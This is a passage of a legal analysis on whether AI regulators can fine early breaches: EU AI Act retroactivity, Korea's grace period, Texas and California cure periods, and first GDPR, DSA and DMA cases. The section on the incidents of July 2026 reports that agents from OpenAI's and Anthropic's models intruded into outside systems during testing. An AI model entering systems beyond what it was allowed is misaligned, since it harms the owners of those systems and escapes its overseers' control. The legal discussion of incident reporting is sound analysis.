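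On balance, the provider has the better argument. Its weakest point is that it relies on the difference between entry into force and application. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes describes retroactivity as applying a law to conduct before the law "came into force", and Article 101 came into force with the rest of the Act in August 2024. A court could use that wording to allow the fine, but it would have to explain why a penalty that the Act had expressly postponed was nevertheless "applicable".

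The same question could also reach the courts through the Act's first bans, on practices such as social scoring. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, but the fines for breaking them applied only from 2 August 2025. If a regulator fined a company for a banned practice that ended in spring 2025, a court ruling on that six-month gap would probably settle most of the argument about the longer gap.

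A provider would gain little by arguing that nobody else was punished in the first year. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that long toleration of conduct can sometimes amount to decriminalisation, but a conviction is not unforeseeable merely because others escaped prosecution. The provider's case depends on Article 101 not having applied, which is a matter of law regardless of how active the AI Office was.

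### Breaches that continued after 2 August 2026

Suppose a provider had no copyright policy from 2 August 2025 until 2 February 2027. Its breach lasted eighteen months, and enforcement covered the last six. The provider has no retroactivity defence for those six months, because both the duty and the penalty applied then. The dispute is about whether the first twelve months can increase the fine.

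Counting the months before enforcement began could increase a fine a good deal, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider an infringement's duration. If the Commission set the fine in proportion to time, counting eighteen months instead of six would triple it.

The Strasbourg court has sometimes allowed a state to treat a long offence as one act and apply the newest law to all of it. In *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015), Czech courts had convicted a man of abusing someone who lived with him. They applied an offence that was newer than some of the abuse. The court found no violation of Article 7, for three main reasons:

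- Czech law already treated a continuing offence as a single act, judged under the law in force when it ended.
- The earlier acts would also have been punishable under the older law.
- The man's penalty was no heavier than if the courts had assessed the earlier and later acts separately.

A fine for all eighteen months would be hard to justify on this basis. The missing copyright policy was unlawful in the first year, but it was not punishable under Article 101. Including those months would also produce a heavier penalty than assessing the two periods separately, since the first period alone would carry no fine. In *Veeber v. Estonia (no. 2)* (2003), the court found a violation because the conviction for a continuing offence was unforeseeable under the earlier law and led to a heavier sentence.

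The Commission would therefore be safest measuring duration from 2 August 2026, though it could probably still mention the first year as background. In *Achour v. France* (2006), the Strasbourg court allowed a state to take account of an old conviction when punishing a new offence, under a stricter reoffending law passed between the two. The law was not retroactive in the strict sense because the penalty was for the new offence. A provider that had ignored a duty for a year before enforcement began would also struggle to claim in September 2026 that it had overlooked the duty.

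The AI Act does not define a continuing infringement, so the first cases will have to settle, for each duty, whether a missed deadline is one. This may be the most contested point in practice.

### How the UK Information Commissioner treated old and new conduct

Britain's data protection regulator faced a similar problem after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply on 25 May 2018. The GDPR allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The British law it replaced, the Data Protection Act 1998, capped fines at £500,000.

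In October 2018, the Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000 over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an app developer had harvested users' data and shared it with a political consultancy. The GDPR was already in force, but the conduct predated it, so the Commissioner imposed the maximum fine under the old law. The GDPR maximum of 4% of annual revenue would have been about $1.6 billion, based on Facebook's 2017 revenue of about $40 billion. Facebook appealed, then settled in 2019 by paying the fine without admitting liability.

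The conduct in the Marriott case continued past the change. Attackers entered the computer systems of Starwood, a hotel group, in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 but did not discover the intrusion until September 2018. In October 2020 the Commissioner fined Marriott £18.4 million for failing to protect guests' data. The fine covered only Marriott's failures from 25 May 2018, which was less than four months of the roughly four-year intrusion.

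Both decisions are consistent with *Toshiba*, although they come from a regulator and would not bind an EU court. The Commissioner could still fine Facebook for old conduct by using an old penalty. The AI Act is unusual because there is no earlier penalty to use, so if the Commission divided a breach in the same way, the provider would pay nothing for the part before August 2026.

### Investigating the first year without punishing it

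The rule against retroactive punishment limits fines, but the Commission can still ask about earlier events because Article 91 lets it request any information it needs to assess compliance. How a provider tested a model in 2025 may well be relevant to whether the provider manages the model's risks properly today.

If the provider gives a misleading answer in November 2026, that is new conduct, and the European Commission can fine the provider for it under a separate ground in Article 101, even if the provider could not be fined for the event it was asked about. Answering honestly is therefore much safer for a company worried about something that happened in the first year.

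Corrective measures also apply to future conduct. If a model released in March 2026 still lacks an adequate safeguard in October, an order to add one governs what the provider does next, so it falls within the *Moravia* rule about future effects.

A provider might argue that a recall is really a penalty. The Strasbourg court decides for itself what counts as one. In *G.I.E.M. and Others v. Italy* (2018), it applied Article 7 to the confiscation of illegally developed land, although Italy had imposed it without an ordinary criminal conviction. Withdrawing a model because it is dangerous now would probably not count as a penalty, but withdrawing one that the provider has already made safe would look far more like one. It would also be hard to reconcile with Article 93, which requires measures to be necessary.

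The same reasoning limits interim measures under the Commission's implementing regulation, which require both an urgent risk and apparent evidence of an infringement. A breach from 2025 might supply the evidence, but it will rarely still pose an urgent risk if the provider has since fixed it.

Under EU competition law, the Commission can also formally declare that a company broke the rules in the past if it has a legitimate interest in doing so. The AI Act does not expressly give it this power over model providers. A breach that began and ended in the first year may therefore never appear in a formal decision, even if the Commission has good evidence of it.

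### The position in the United States

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which punish conduct retroactively. Since *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court has applied this ban only to criminal punishment, and it gives much more weight to the legislature's label for a penalty than the European Court of Human Rights does. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), about Alaska's sex offender register, the Court required "the clearest proof" before treating a law labelled civil as criminal. The civil penalty in California's SB 53 would therefore probably fall outside the ban.

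Companies facing civil penalties have a weaker protection. Courts presume that a new law does not increase liability for past conduct unless the legislature clearly provided for that. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a woman had sued her former employer over sexual harassment, and Congress passed a law allowing damages in such cases while her appeal was pending. The Supreme Court refused to apply the law to the earlier harassment because it would have increased the employer's liability for past conduct without clear direction from Congress. If Congress had given that direction, the employer would have had to rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which leaves legislatures considerable freedom to make civil laws retroactive.

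*Landgraf* concerns federal statutes, but California's courts apply a similar presumption against retroactivity to state laws, as in *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988). SB 53 had no pre-enforcement period, so the presumption matters mainly if the state changes the law. If California raised the maximum penalty to $10 million in 2027 without clearly making the increase retroactive, a violation in 2026 would still carry a maximum of $1 million.

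American companies can also argue that they had no fair notice of what the law required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the federal broadcasting regulator had changed its policy on brief swearing and nudity, then applied the new policy to programmes that had already aired. The Supreme Court set aside the regulator's decisions because the broadcasters could not have known that this material would break the rules.

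For decades, drug companies treated their sales representatives as exempt from overtime pay, and the Department of Labor never objected. When the department announced a stricter interpretation, the Supreme Court declined to defer to it in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), partly because the long inaction had made the change an unfair surprise. A few months without enforcement of a new AI law are weaker grounds for claiming unfair surprise, because regulators need time to prepare their first cases and a developer cannot reasonably take that delay for approval.

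Under SB 53, each large developer writes the framework it must follow, so it can hardly claim that it did not know what it had promised. Fair notice may still matter if the wording is ambiguous, as OpenAI has conceded about one part of its framework. A developer could then argue that it should not be penalized based on a reading the state adopted afterwards.

The closest American support for fining conduct in a gap like the EU's is a criminal case, *Dobbert v. Florida* (1977). The death penalty statute in force when Dobbert committed two murders later turned out to be invalid, and Florida replaced it. The Supreme Court let the state apply the replacement because Dobbert had notice from the old statute of how seriously the state regarded murder. A published penalty can thus serve as a warning even if it has no legal force. Unlike Dobbert, however, providers could see from the text of the AI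 Act that the penalty did not yet apply.

### The incidents of July 2026

The known intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took place before 2 August 2026. The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not cover models in testing. Even if it does, the Commission probably cannot fine them for the break-ins themselves, but it may be able to fine them for what they did, or failed to do, afterwards.

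The table assumes that the Act covers the model and that the incident was serious enough to trigger the duty in question. The examples are hypothetical.

| What the company did | When the breach occurred | Could the Commission fine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Let an agent enter an outside system on 12 July | Before enforcement | Probably not |
| Reported the incident late, on 30 July | Before enforcement | Probably not |
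| Knew of the incident in July but had still not reported it in September | Arguably continued after enforcement began | Probably, for the time since 2 August |
| Discovered the July incident in September and then failed to report it | After enforcement began | Yes |
| Left the same fault in its test environment until 15 September | Continued after enforcement began | Yes, for about six weeks |
| Gave a misleading answer about the incident in November | After enforcement began | Yes |

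Reporting is the easiest duty to tie to a date. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents by the end of July, so if those first reports were late, the delay ended before the Commission could fine anyone. But the Code of Practice also requires signatories to send updates while an incident remains unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Some of those deadlines could easily have fallen after 2 August. Missing one would not automatically breach the Act, but it would be evidence that the company had not reported properly.

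An incident that happened before enforcement began can also create a duty afterward. If a company searched its past test runs in October, as Anthropic had done earlier, and found an intrusion from June, its duty to report "without undue delay" would presumably begin when it learned of the intrusion. Any failure to report it would then fall entirely after the enforcement date, even though the intrusion happened before.

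The Commission would still have to show that the event was a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent's intrusion into a company's systems may not qualify if it caused no lasting damage. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches more broadly, so a signatory could break its promise under the Code without breaching the Act.

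The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to maintain adequate cybersecurity are continuous. If OpenAI or Anthropic had properly repaired its test environment by the end of July, there would be no breach left to punish on this point. If the fault remained, the July incident would make negligence much easier to prove, because the company could no longer claim that it did not know about the danger. The Commission would be using the incident as evidence of what the company knew in August, not punishing the incident itself. Its November questions about how the companies had changed their safety practices are directly relevant to whether they had repaired the fault.

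A documentation breach can continue in the same way. A provider must keep its technical records for a released model up to date, including its account of adversarial testing. If those records left out an important test from July, the breach would continue until the provider added it. The later deadline for models released before August 2025 would apply too.

A fine that depended on treating an unreleased model as covered would also face the objection that the law was unclear. The Strasbourg court allows a state to enforce a rule for the first time without a precedent, if its interpretation is reasonable and consistent with the essence of the offence. But in *Žaja v. Croatia* (2016), it found a violation of Article 7 where a conviction rested on an ambiguous provision that had been interpreted in different ways. The Commission's representatives have given two different explanations of when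 the Act begins to cover a test, and a company's lawyers would certainly cite both.

The Commission could avoid much of this difficulty if a company released one of the models after 2 August. The company would need an adequate assessment of the model's systemic risks from the day of release. An assessment that ignored the model's behaviour in July would be inadequate when the company relied on it, so the Commission could fine the company without applying Article 101 to anything that happened before August.

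## In what ways do regulators waive or soften sanctions for early breaches?

A model provider that breached the EU's AI Act in the Act's first year can probably rely on non-retroactivity to avoid a fine. A company that breached South Korea's AI Basic Act in early 2026 has to rely instead on the enforcing ministry's announcement that it would hold back on fines, because the ministry already had the power to impose them.

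Regulators make some of these concessions through their own policies, and legislatures make others by statute. The policies are usually easier to change than the statutes.

| Form | Example | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period on fines | South Korea, AI Basic Act | The ministry that enforces the Act | 22 January 2027 at the earliest |
| Good-faith promise | EU, signatories of the Code of Practice | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
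| Cure period | Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Legislature | No end date |
| Cure period | California Consumer Privacy Act | Legislature | Ended by voters on 1 January 2023 |
| Discretion written into a regulation | California, section 7301 | Privacy agency, case by case | No end date |
| Postponement of the duty | EU high-risk systems; Colorado's AI Act | Legislature | On the new date of application |

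### South Korea's grace period

The AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and to label the AI's output. It also sets rules for "high-impact" AI in ten fields, such as hiring and healthcare, and safety duties for the most powerful systems. These requirements all took effect on 22 January 2026.

The Ministry of Science and ICT created the grace period itself. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, reports that National Assembly member Hwang Jeonga introduced a bill in April 2025 to delay enforcement for three years. The bill failed to win support in committee, and the ministry denied that it had decided on such a delay. The ministry then used the grace period to achieve part of the same result without changing the statute.

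The Ministry of Science and ICT at first planned to defer only fines. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported the plan in September 2025, and the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* confirmed it in November. Meanwhile, according to Asia Business Daily, the minister, Bae Kyunghoon, had told the Assembly that the government was also considering a pause in investigations because start-ups felt under pressure. The final terms, which the ministry announced the day before the Act took effect, deferred fines and paused investigations.

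Under those terms, the ministry defers fines for at least a year and investigates only in the most exceptional cases. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* gives deaths, human rights violations and national damage as examples. The law firm Shin & Kim adds that the pause also covers corrective orders, which require a company to fix a breach.

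It is unclear whether the exceptions also apply to fines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, applies them to both investigations and fines, while Digital Today mentions them only for investigations. If Digital Today's version is complete, the ministry could investigate a death in 2026 and find a serious breach, but its promise not to fine the company that year would still apply.

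The fines are small in any case, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,300), according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The Korea Herald reports that the ministry can fine a company only for ignoring a corrective order. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists two more grounds: failing to give users advance notice and, for larger foreign companies, failing to appoint a local representative. Chambers is probably right, since it sets out the grounds given in Article 43 of the Act.

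The safety duties for the most powerful systems are not on that list. If a developer never assesses the risks of such a system, the ministry must first order it to do so, and can fine it only if it disobeys. Because orders are also on hold during the grace period, developers face almost no sanction for breaching these duties. This may not matter much yet, because the government said in January that no existing model met all the criteria for the duties to apply. Park is less sure, and cites projections that a few American models exceed the computing threshold, although a system must also meet two other criteria.

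The Korean ministry has promised to defer fines, but this leaves open whether it could later fine companies for what they did in 2026. For example, a company that launched a chatbot in February 2026 without telling users that it was AI, then added the notice in December, would have broken the law for ten months and could still be fined for it after the deferral ends.

The company's best argument would be that the ministry meant to spare all conduct in the grace period. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, an opinion piece from an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Collecting a year's worth of fines as soon as the grace period ended would seem inconsistent with that aim. But if the company still had no notice in February 2027, this argument would not cover the days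 after the grace period.

The ministry has not fixed an end date. Officials told The Korea Herald that they might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions, but they do not appear to have announced an extension by the end of September 2026.

The ministry may have reason to extend the grace period for fines. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that its support desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about the transparency duties and 117 about how to tell whether a system was high-impact. The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, but has allowed itself until the middle of that year, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026). Companies could therefore become liable to fines several months before they see the revised criteria. The ministry could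 avoid this by extending the grace period only for high-impact systems, and still start enforcing the simpler user-notification duty on time.

### The European Commission's promise to Code signatories

The Commission's promise to treat Code signatories as acting in good faith covered only commitments they had not yet carried out in the first year. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission said the AI Office would not regard these companies as having broken their commitments or "reproach them for violating the AI Act".

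"Will not reproach" could mean that the Office would refrain from criticising signatories only during that year, or that it would never hold that year's shortcomings against them. For example, a signatory might have committed to using outside evaluators but had none in place until May 2026. Under the first reading, the Commission may now criticise the delay because the Office's promise expired in August, while under the second, the delay is permanently forgiven.

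The Commission's wording fits the broader meaning reasonably well, because it ties the promise to what signatories had not yet done in the first year. The Commission had no power to fine anyone during that year, so a promise limited to it would not have spared anyone a fine. Such a promise would still have had some value, because a signatory could have discussed its gaps with the Office without being treated as a lawbreaker.

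Neither meaning protects a signatory whose gap lasted beyond 2 August 2026. The Commission said in the same answer that full enforcement would begin on that date, so the company could hardly claim that it expected more time. The Commission also promised nothing to a signatory that made no attempt to carry out the Code. A company that hid a serious incident in January 2026, for example, would struggle to argue that it was still putting the relevant commitment into practice.

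Companies that had not signed the voluntary code got no comparable promise. But the guidelines encouraged any provider that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when it would comply, and the provider could later use that correspondence as evidence of good faith. Two companies with the same gap in their documentation could still have been treated differently depending on whether they had signed. The Commission presumably wanted to make signing attractive.

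### Cure periods in Texas and California

Under a cure period, a company has to correct its breach to avoid a penalty. But during Korea's grace period, the chatbot company in the example avoided a fine all year and would have done so even if it corrected nothing.

Texas' AI law gives companies 60 days to cure an alleged violation. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and he must first send the company a written notice that identifies the alleged violation. He may not sue during the 60 days, or afterwards if the company has cured the violation in time, sent him a statement saying so with supporting documents, and changed its internal policies to prevent a repetition.

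For example, the law requires hospitals to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. If the attorney general notifies a hospital on 1 March that it has not done so, the hospital has until the end of April to start informing patients and send him evidence of the change. If it meets that deadline, it pays no penalty for the months in which it failed to inform them. Otherwise, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable. The range for an uncurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000.

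The statute does not define "curable", although the penalty for an uncurable violation is at least $68,000 higher than for a curable one. The hospital can start informing patients before treatment, but it cannot do this for patients it has already treated. A court might accept the change of practice as a cure, or it might decide that each past failure is uncurable. Even for an uncurable violation, the attorney general would have to give notice and wait 60 days before suing.

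The Texas right to cure has no expiry date, so it softens sanctions for early and later breaches alike. A company that breaks the law in 2030 will get the same 60 days to fix the problem as one that broke it in the first week. A company can therefore wait for a notice before fixing a problem, if it is confident it can do so within 60 days. If it makes a false statement to the attorney general, it risks a separate penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for breaching that statement.

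California at first gave businesses an automatic period to cure breaches of its privacy law, but later dropped it. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives people rights over data that businesses hold about them, took effect in January 2020, and the attorney general could enforce it from that July. A business violated the Act only if it failed to cure an alleged breach within 30 days of being notified. In Texas, by contrast, a breach cured in time is still a violation, but the attorney general cannot sue over it.

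In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, a privacy law that ended businesses' automatic right to time to cure a violation from 1 January 2023. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which may still give a business time to cure but does not have to. In deciding, the agency may consider whether the business lacked intent to break the law and whether it had tried to fix the problem before hearing from the agency. A business that does nothing until a notice arrives is therefore worse off than it was in 2021.

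### Section 7301 of California's privacy regulations

The agency's own rules allow a related kind of leniency. Under section 7301 of title 11 of the California Code of Regulations, the agency may consider all relevant facts when deciding whether to pursue an investigation, including the time between a requirement taking effect and the alleged violation, and any good-faith efforts to comply.

The agency will soon be able to apply this section to new rules on automated decisions. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire, must tell those people beforehand. An employer that sends a defective notice in February 2027, after asking lawyers to review it, has a good case for leniency, but an employer that has still sent no notice by February 2029 has almost none, because it has had two years to write one.

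Section 7301 concerns the agency's decision whether to investigate and does not reduce a fine, though lawyers sometimes describe it as a mitigating factor. If the agency does investigate, a separate provision in the statute requires the agency and the courts to consider the business's good-faith cooperation when they set the fine. The employer in the first example could therefore ask the agency not to investigate and, if that failed, cooperate in the hope of a smaller fine.

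Under the section, the agency "may" consider these facts but does not have to, and there is no set number of months after which a requirement stops being new. A business therefore cannot rely on the section as a Texas business can rely on the 60 days. But the agency can act immediately against a company that deliberately ignores a new rule, which the Texas attorney general cannot do.

The agency adopted section 7301 during a dispute over its own missed deadline. Proposition 24 required it to finish its main regulations by July 2022, a year before enforcement was due to begin, but it completed the first set only in March 2023. The California Chamber of Commerce sued, and in June 2023 a judge delayed enforcement of the new regulations until March 2024 to give businesses the full year. An appeals court reversed this in February 2024 because the statute did not guarantee a year between the final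 regulations and enforcement. Businesses that wanted more time then had to rely on the agency's discretion under section 7301.

### Postponing the duty itself

A legislature can go further and postpone the date when the rules start to apply. A company that does not comply before then breaks no law, so the regulator has no sanction to waive.

The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, to August 2028. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, and no later than these dates. The legislature chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan for. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing the duties without them and changing the law a second time.

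The EU's postponement will in effect permanently exempt some systems, because the AI Act's high-risk duties mostly do not apply to systems already on the market when those duties begin. The delay gives suppliers of recruitment software, for example, sixteen more months to release a version they can keep selling indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. The Korean grace period does not have this effect, because a company that launches a product during it must still comply with Korea's law.

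Colorado has postponed its AI rules more than once. The state's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 the state moved that date to 30 June 2026, as Park notes. In May 2026 the legislature replaced the Act with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027.

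An employer in Denver that used an unchecked hiring tool in March 2026 would have breached the Act under the original timetable, but not under the revised one. An employer that spent money in 2025 on impact assessments, which the Act required but the new law does not, cannot recover that money from the state. Colorado never had to decide what to do about early breaches, because each postponement removed a duty before it took effect.

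### Can a company hold the regulator to its promise?

Postponements and statutory cure periods bind the regulator because they are law. If the Texas attorney general sued ten days after sending a notice, the company could ask the court to dismiss the case. The Korean grace period and the Commission's answer on the Code are promises about how authorities will use their discretion, and a company relying on one would need a legal principle to enforce it.

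In EU law that principle is the protection of legitimate expectations. To rely on it, a company must show that it received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised and reliable source, and that the assurances complied with the law.

A signatory could make a fairly good case if the Commission tried to fine it for a gap that it closed in spring 2026. The assurance came from the Commission itself and was compatible with the law, because Article 101 says that the Commission "may" impose fines and so need not. The company would have difficulty showing that the promise was "unconditional", since it depended on good faith and covered only commitments that were not yet fully in place. In its leniency notice for cartels, which offers immunity or lower fines to companies that report their own cartel, the Commission acknowledges that the notice creates legitimate expectations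 on which companies may rely. Its answer on the Code contains no such acknowledgement.

The signatory may never need this argument, because non-retroactivity probably already protects it from fines for a breach that ended before enforcement began. The promise would matter more if a court rejected that defence and allowed the Commission to fine companies for breaches during the first year.

Korean law has a similar principle, which may well decide the outcome there because the ministry could already fine companies in 2026. Article 12 of the General Act on Public Administration requires agencies to protect people's legitimate and reasonable trust in them, unless this would seriously harm the public interest or the interests of others. The chatbot company that added its notice in December 2026 could rely on this if the ministry fined it in 2027. A company whose system had contributed to a death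 would have a much weaker claim, because the ministry had announced an exception for investigating such cases and the public interest in acting would be strong.

Companies in the United States find it harder to hold the government to a promise. The usual doctrine is estoppel, which prevents someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a home-care provider had followed incorrect advice from a government contractor about which Medicare payments it could claim. The Supreme Court let the government recover the money, holding that estoppel does not apply to the government on the same terms as to other litigants. California's courts are somewhat more generous. Since *City of Long Beach v. Mansell* (1970), they have allowed estoppel against the government where the injustice of refusing it would outweigh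 the harm to public policy.

A company has a stronger defense if a regulator told it that its conduct was lawful. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), prosecutors charged a company with discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Supreme Court held that the company should have been allowed to show that the government's regulations had misled it into thinking it didn't need one. A company that relies on a grace period is in a different position, because it knows it is breaking the law and has been told only that it won't be fined for now.

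In the United States, people who think a regulator is too lenient have little power to make it act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. If a federal agency announced a grace period for an AI law, people harmed by an AI system probably could not force the agency to enforce the law sooner, unless Congress had limited its discretion.

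### Other authorities and private claimants

A promise from one regulator does not normally bind another. In 2003, the European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million for charging competitors so much for access to its network that they could not match its retail prices, even though Germany's telecoms regulator had reviewed and approved its charges. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in *Deutsche Telekom v Commission* (2010) because the company could have narrowed the gap between its access charges and retail prices by raising the latter. Similarly, if the AI Office is lenient with a Code signatory, a national data protection authority can still act against the company for unlawfully training its model on personal data. In Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT has suspended only its own enforcement of the AI Basic Act.

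A regulator's leniency does not bind private claimants. A company that reports a cartel to the European Commission can escape its fine completely, but the customers it overcharged can still sue it for damages. A 2014 EU directive limits how much of the other cartel members' share of damages the company may have to pay, but it remains liable.

The EU's AI Act gives people no general right to damages, so an author who objects to the use of a book in training would have to sue under copyright law. The provider could not use the AI Office's view that it had acted in good faith as a defence. In a claim under ordinary liability law, a national court might treat a breach of the Act as evidence of carelessness, and the Office's view would not bind the court.

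Texas's AI law does not allow private lawsuits, so a company that cures a violation within 60 days can usually consider the matter finished under that law. California's privacy act lets people sue after certain data breaches, but gives the business 30 days to cure the violation before it can owe them statutory damages. Under the act, improving security after a breach does not count as a cure.

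## How did the first cases go under earlier digital laws?

By early December 2026 the AI Office had not decided a case against a model provider. The first decisions under earlier digital laws give some idea of how long a decision takes, how large the fines are and how courts rule on challenges.

Digital laws are written in general terms, so a first case matters even to companies not involved in it. For example, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to give people information in an "easily accessible" form, and someone has to decide how many clicks are too many. The first decision also gives other companies an actual fine to compare with the statutory maximum and shows them what evidence the regulator considers sufficient. If the company appeals, other companies learn whether the courts will support the regulator.

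A regulator therefore has good reason to choose its first case carefully. It is unlikely to lose if the breach is obvious, but other companies may learn little from such a case. If it pursues a company prominent enough for the whole industry to notice, that company can afford years of litigation. Settling is quick but usually leaves no ruling on what the law means.

### Google and British Airways under the GDPR

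Two campaign groups complained about Google to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, within three days of the GDPR taking effect on 25 May 2018. One of them acted for 10,000 people, according to the EDPB's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019). That September, the CNIL carried out an online inspection of the sign-up process for Google's Android phones. It fined the company €50 million on 21 January 2019, less than eight months after its new powers began.

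Google appealed and lost. The Council of State (2020), France's highest administrative court, confirmed the breaches. A user needed five actions to find all the relevant information on personalised advertising, and six for location tracking. The link to information on how long Google kept data was on page 68 of a document. Google also obtained consent to personalised advertising through a pre-ticked box.

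Google's arguments that the law was new also failed. Google said it had obtained consent in line with a recommendation the CNIL published in 2013, but the court noted that the recommendation rested on an older directive that was no longer in force. Google also pointed out that in July 2019 the CNIL had given companies six months to adapt to new guidance on cookies. The court did not accept that this helped Google, and it made no difference that the CNIL had imposed a sanction without first giving a formal warning.

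The judgment was less useful for predicting other companies' fines. The Council of State held that the CNIL did not have to explain the figures behind the €50 million fine or tell Google what changes would satisfy the law. Other companies learned that Google's design was unlawful, but had to work out for themselves what a lawful design would be.

The €50 million fine on Google was still far above the CNIL's previous record of €400,000, which it imposed on Uber in December 2018 for a data breach that predated the GDPR, according to Dechert's *French Regulator Imposes the Highest GDPR Fine to Date on Google* (2019). But City AM's *Google hit with €50m fine by French data regulator in GDPR battle* calculates that the law would have allowed more than $4.3 billion.

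Britain's Information Commissioner had more trouble with the size of a fine. In the summer of 2018, attackers entered British Airways' systems with the login details of a supplier's employee and copied card details as customers paid. The attack affected about 430,000 people. The airline did not notice it for more than two months, until an outsider alerted it.

In July 2019 the Commissioner announced that she intended to fine British Airways £183.39 million, about 1.5% of its worldwide turnover. The final penalty, in October 2020, was £20 million, 89% less.

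Only £4 million of this cut was for the pandemic, which had grounded much of the airline's fleet, although people often attribute the cut to it. In the penalty notice, the Commissioner started from £30 million and reduced it by a fifth because the airline had responded quickly and cooperated. Most of the cut therefore came before either reduction. The Commissioner had based the proposed fine partly on an unpublished internal procedure that tied penalties to turnover, but stopped relying on it after British Airways objected. The Commissioner gave no separate discount for the GDPR being new.

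The final notice helped clarify what the GDPR means by "appropriate" security, because the Commissioner listed measures that British Airways could have taken, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. But companies also learned that they could challenge a proposed fine with some hope of success. The AI Office risks the same embarrassment if it mentions a figure before it has a method it can defend, since Article 101 of the AI Act contains no formula either. British Airways did not appeal, so no court examined the Commissioner's final method for setting the fine.

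### Choosing a clear breach

The Commissioner's first GDPR fine had gone to a much smaller business, a London pharmacy called Doorstep Dispensaree. In December 2019 she fined it £275,000 for leaving patients' documents in unlocked containers outside. This was clearly not appropriate security, but a tribunal cut the fine to £92,000 in 2021, mainly because there were far fewer documents than the Commissioner had estimated. Regulators need careful evidence of a breach's extent even when the breach itself is obvious, but large technology companies could learn almost nothing else from the decision.

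The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act was against a famous company for fairly clear breaches. On 5 December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for three transparency failures, described in the Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). X let anyone buy the blue checkmark that marked accounts as "verified", kept an inadequate public database of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

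Outsiders could check much of this themselves. Poland's telecoms regulator, UKE, notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the Act does not require platforms to verify their users but prohibits misleading claims that they have done so. The Commission therefore did not have to decide how thorough verification should be. Pingen (2026) adds in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the deceptive checkmark exposed people to impersonation scams, which gave the Commission a concrete harm to cite.

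The decision still took a long time. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025) dates X's strictest duties from April 2023, when the Commission designated it as a very large platform, although the Act gave designated platforms another four months to comply. The Commission opened its case in December 2023 and took two more years to decide the part about transparency. The case also covered whether X did enough about illegal content and the manipulation of information, but these harder and arguably more important questions were still open when the Commission imposed the fine.

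X then had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations* quotes X's complaint of "grave procedural errors" and "a tortured interpretation" of the Act.

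In September the United States asked to take part in the case on X's side (Rakt, 2026, *L’administration Trump veut défendre le réseau social X devant la justice européenne*). X has called the case the first court challenge to a fine under the Act, so the judgment will probably affect how the Commission runs its other investigations.

### Apple, Meta and Google under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act is a 2022 EU law that sets rules of fair conduct for "gatekeepers", very large technology companies whose services other businesses depend on. The first gatekeepers had to comply from 7 March 2024. Less than three weeks later, the European Commission opened cases against Apple, Meta and Google.

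The Commission could move quickly because parts of the law covered conduct it had dealt with before. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion under ordinary competition law for favouring its own shopping service in search results. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the Court of Justice upheld that decision and that the legislature wrote a ban on such favouritism into the new Act. By 2024, Commission officials had been working on this kind of conduct for well over a decade. The AI Office has no comparable experience in judging whether a provider has assessed the risk of losing control of a model.

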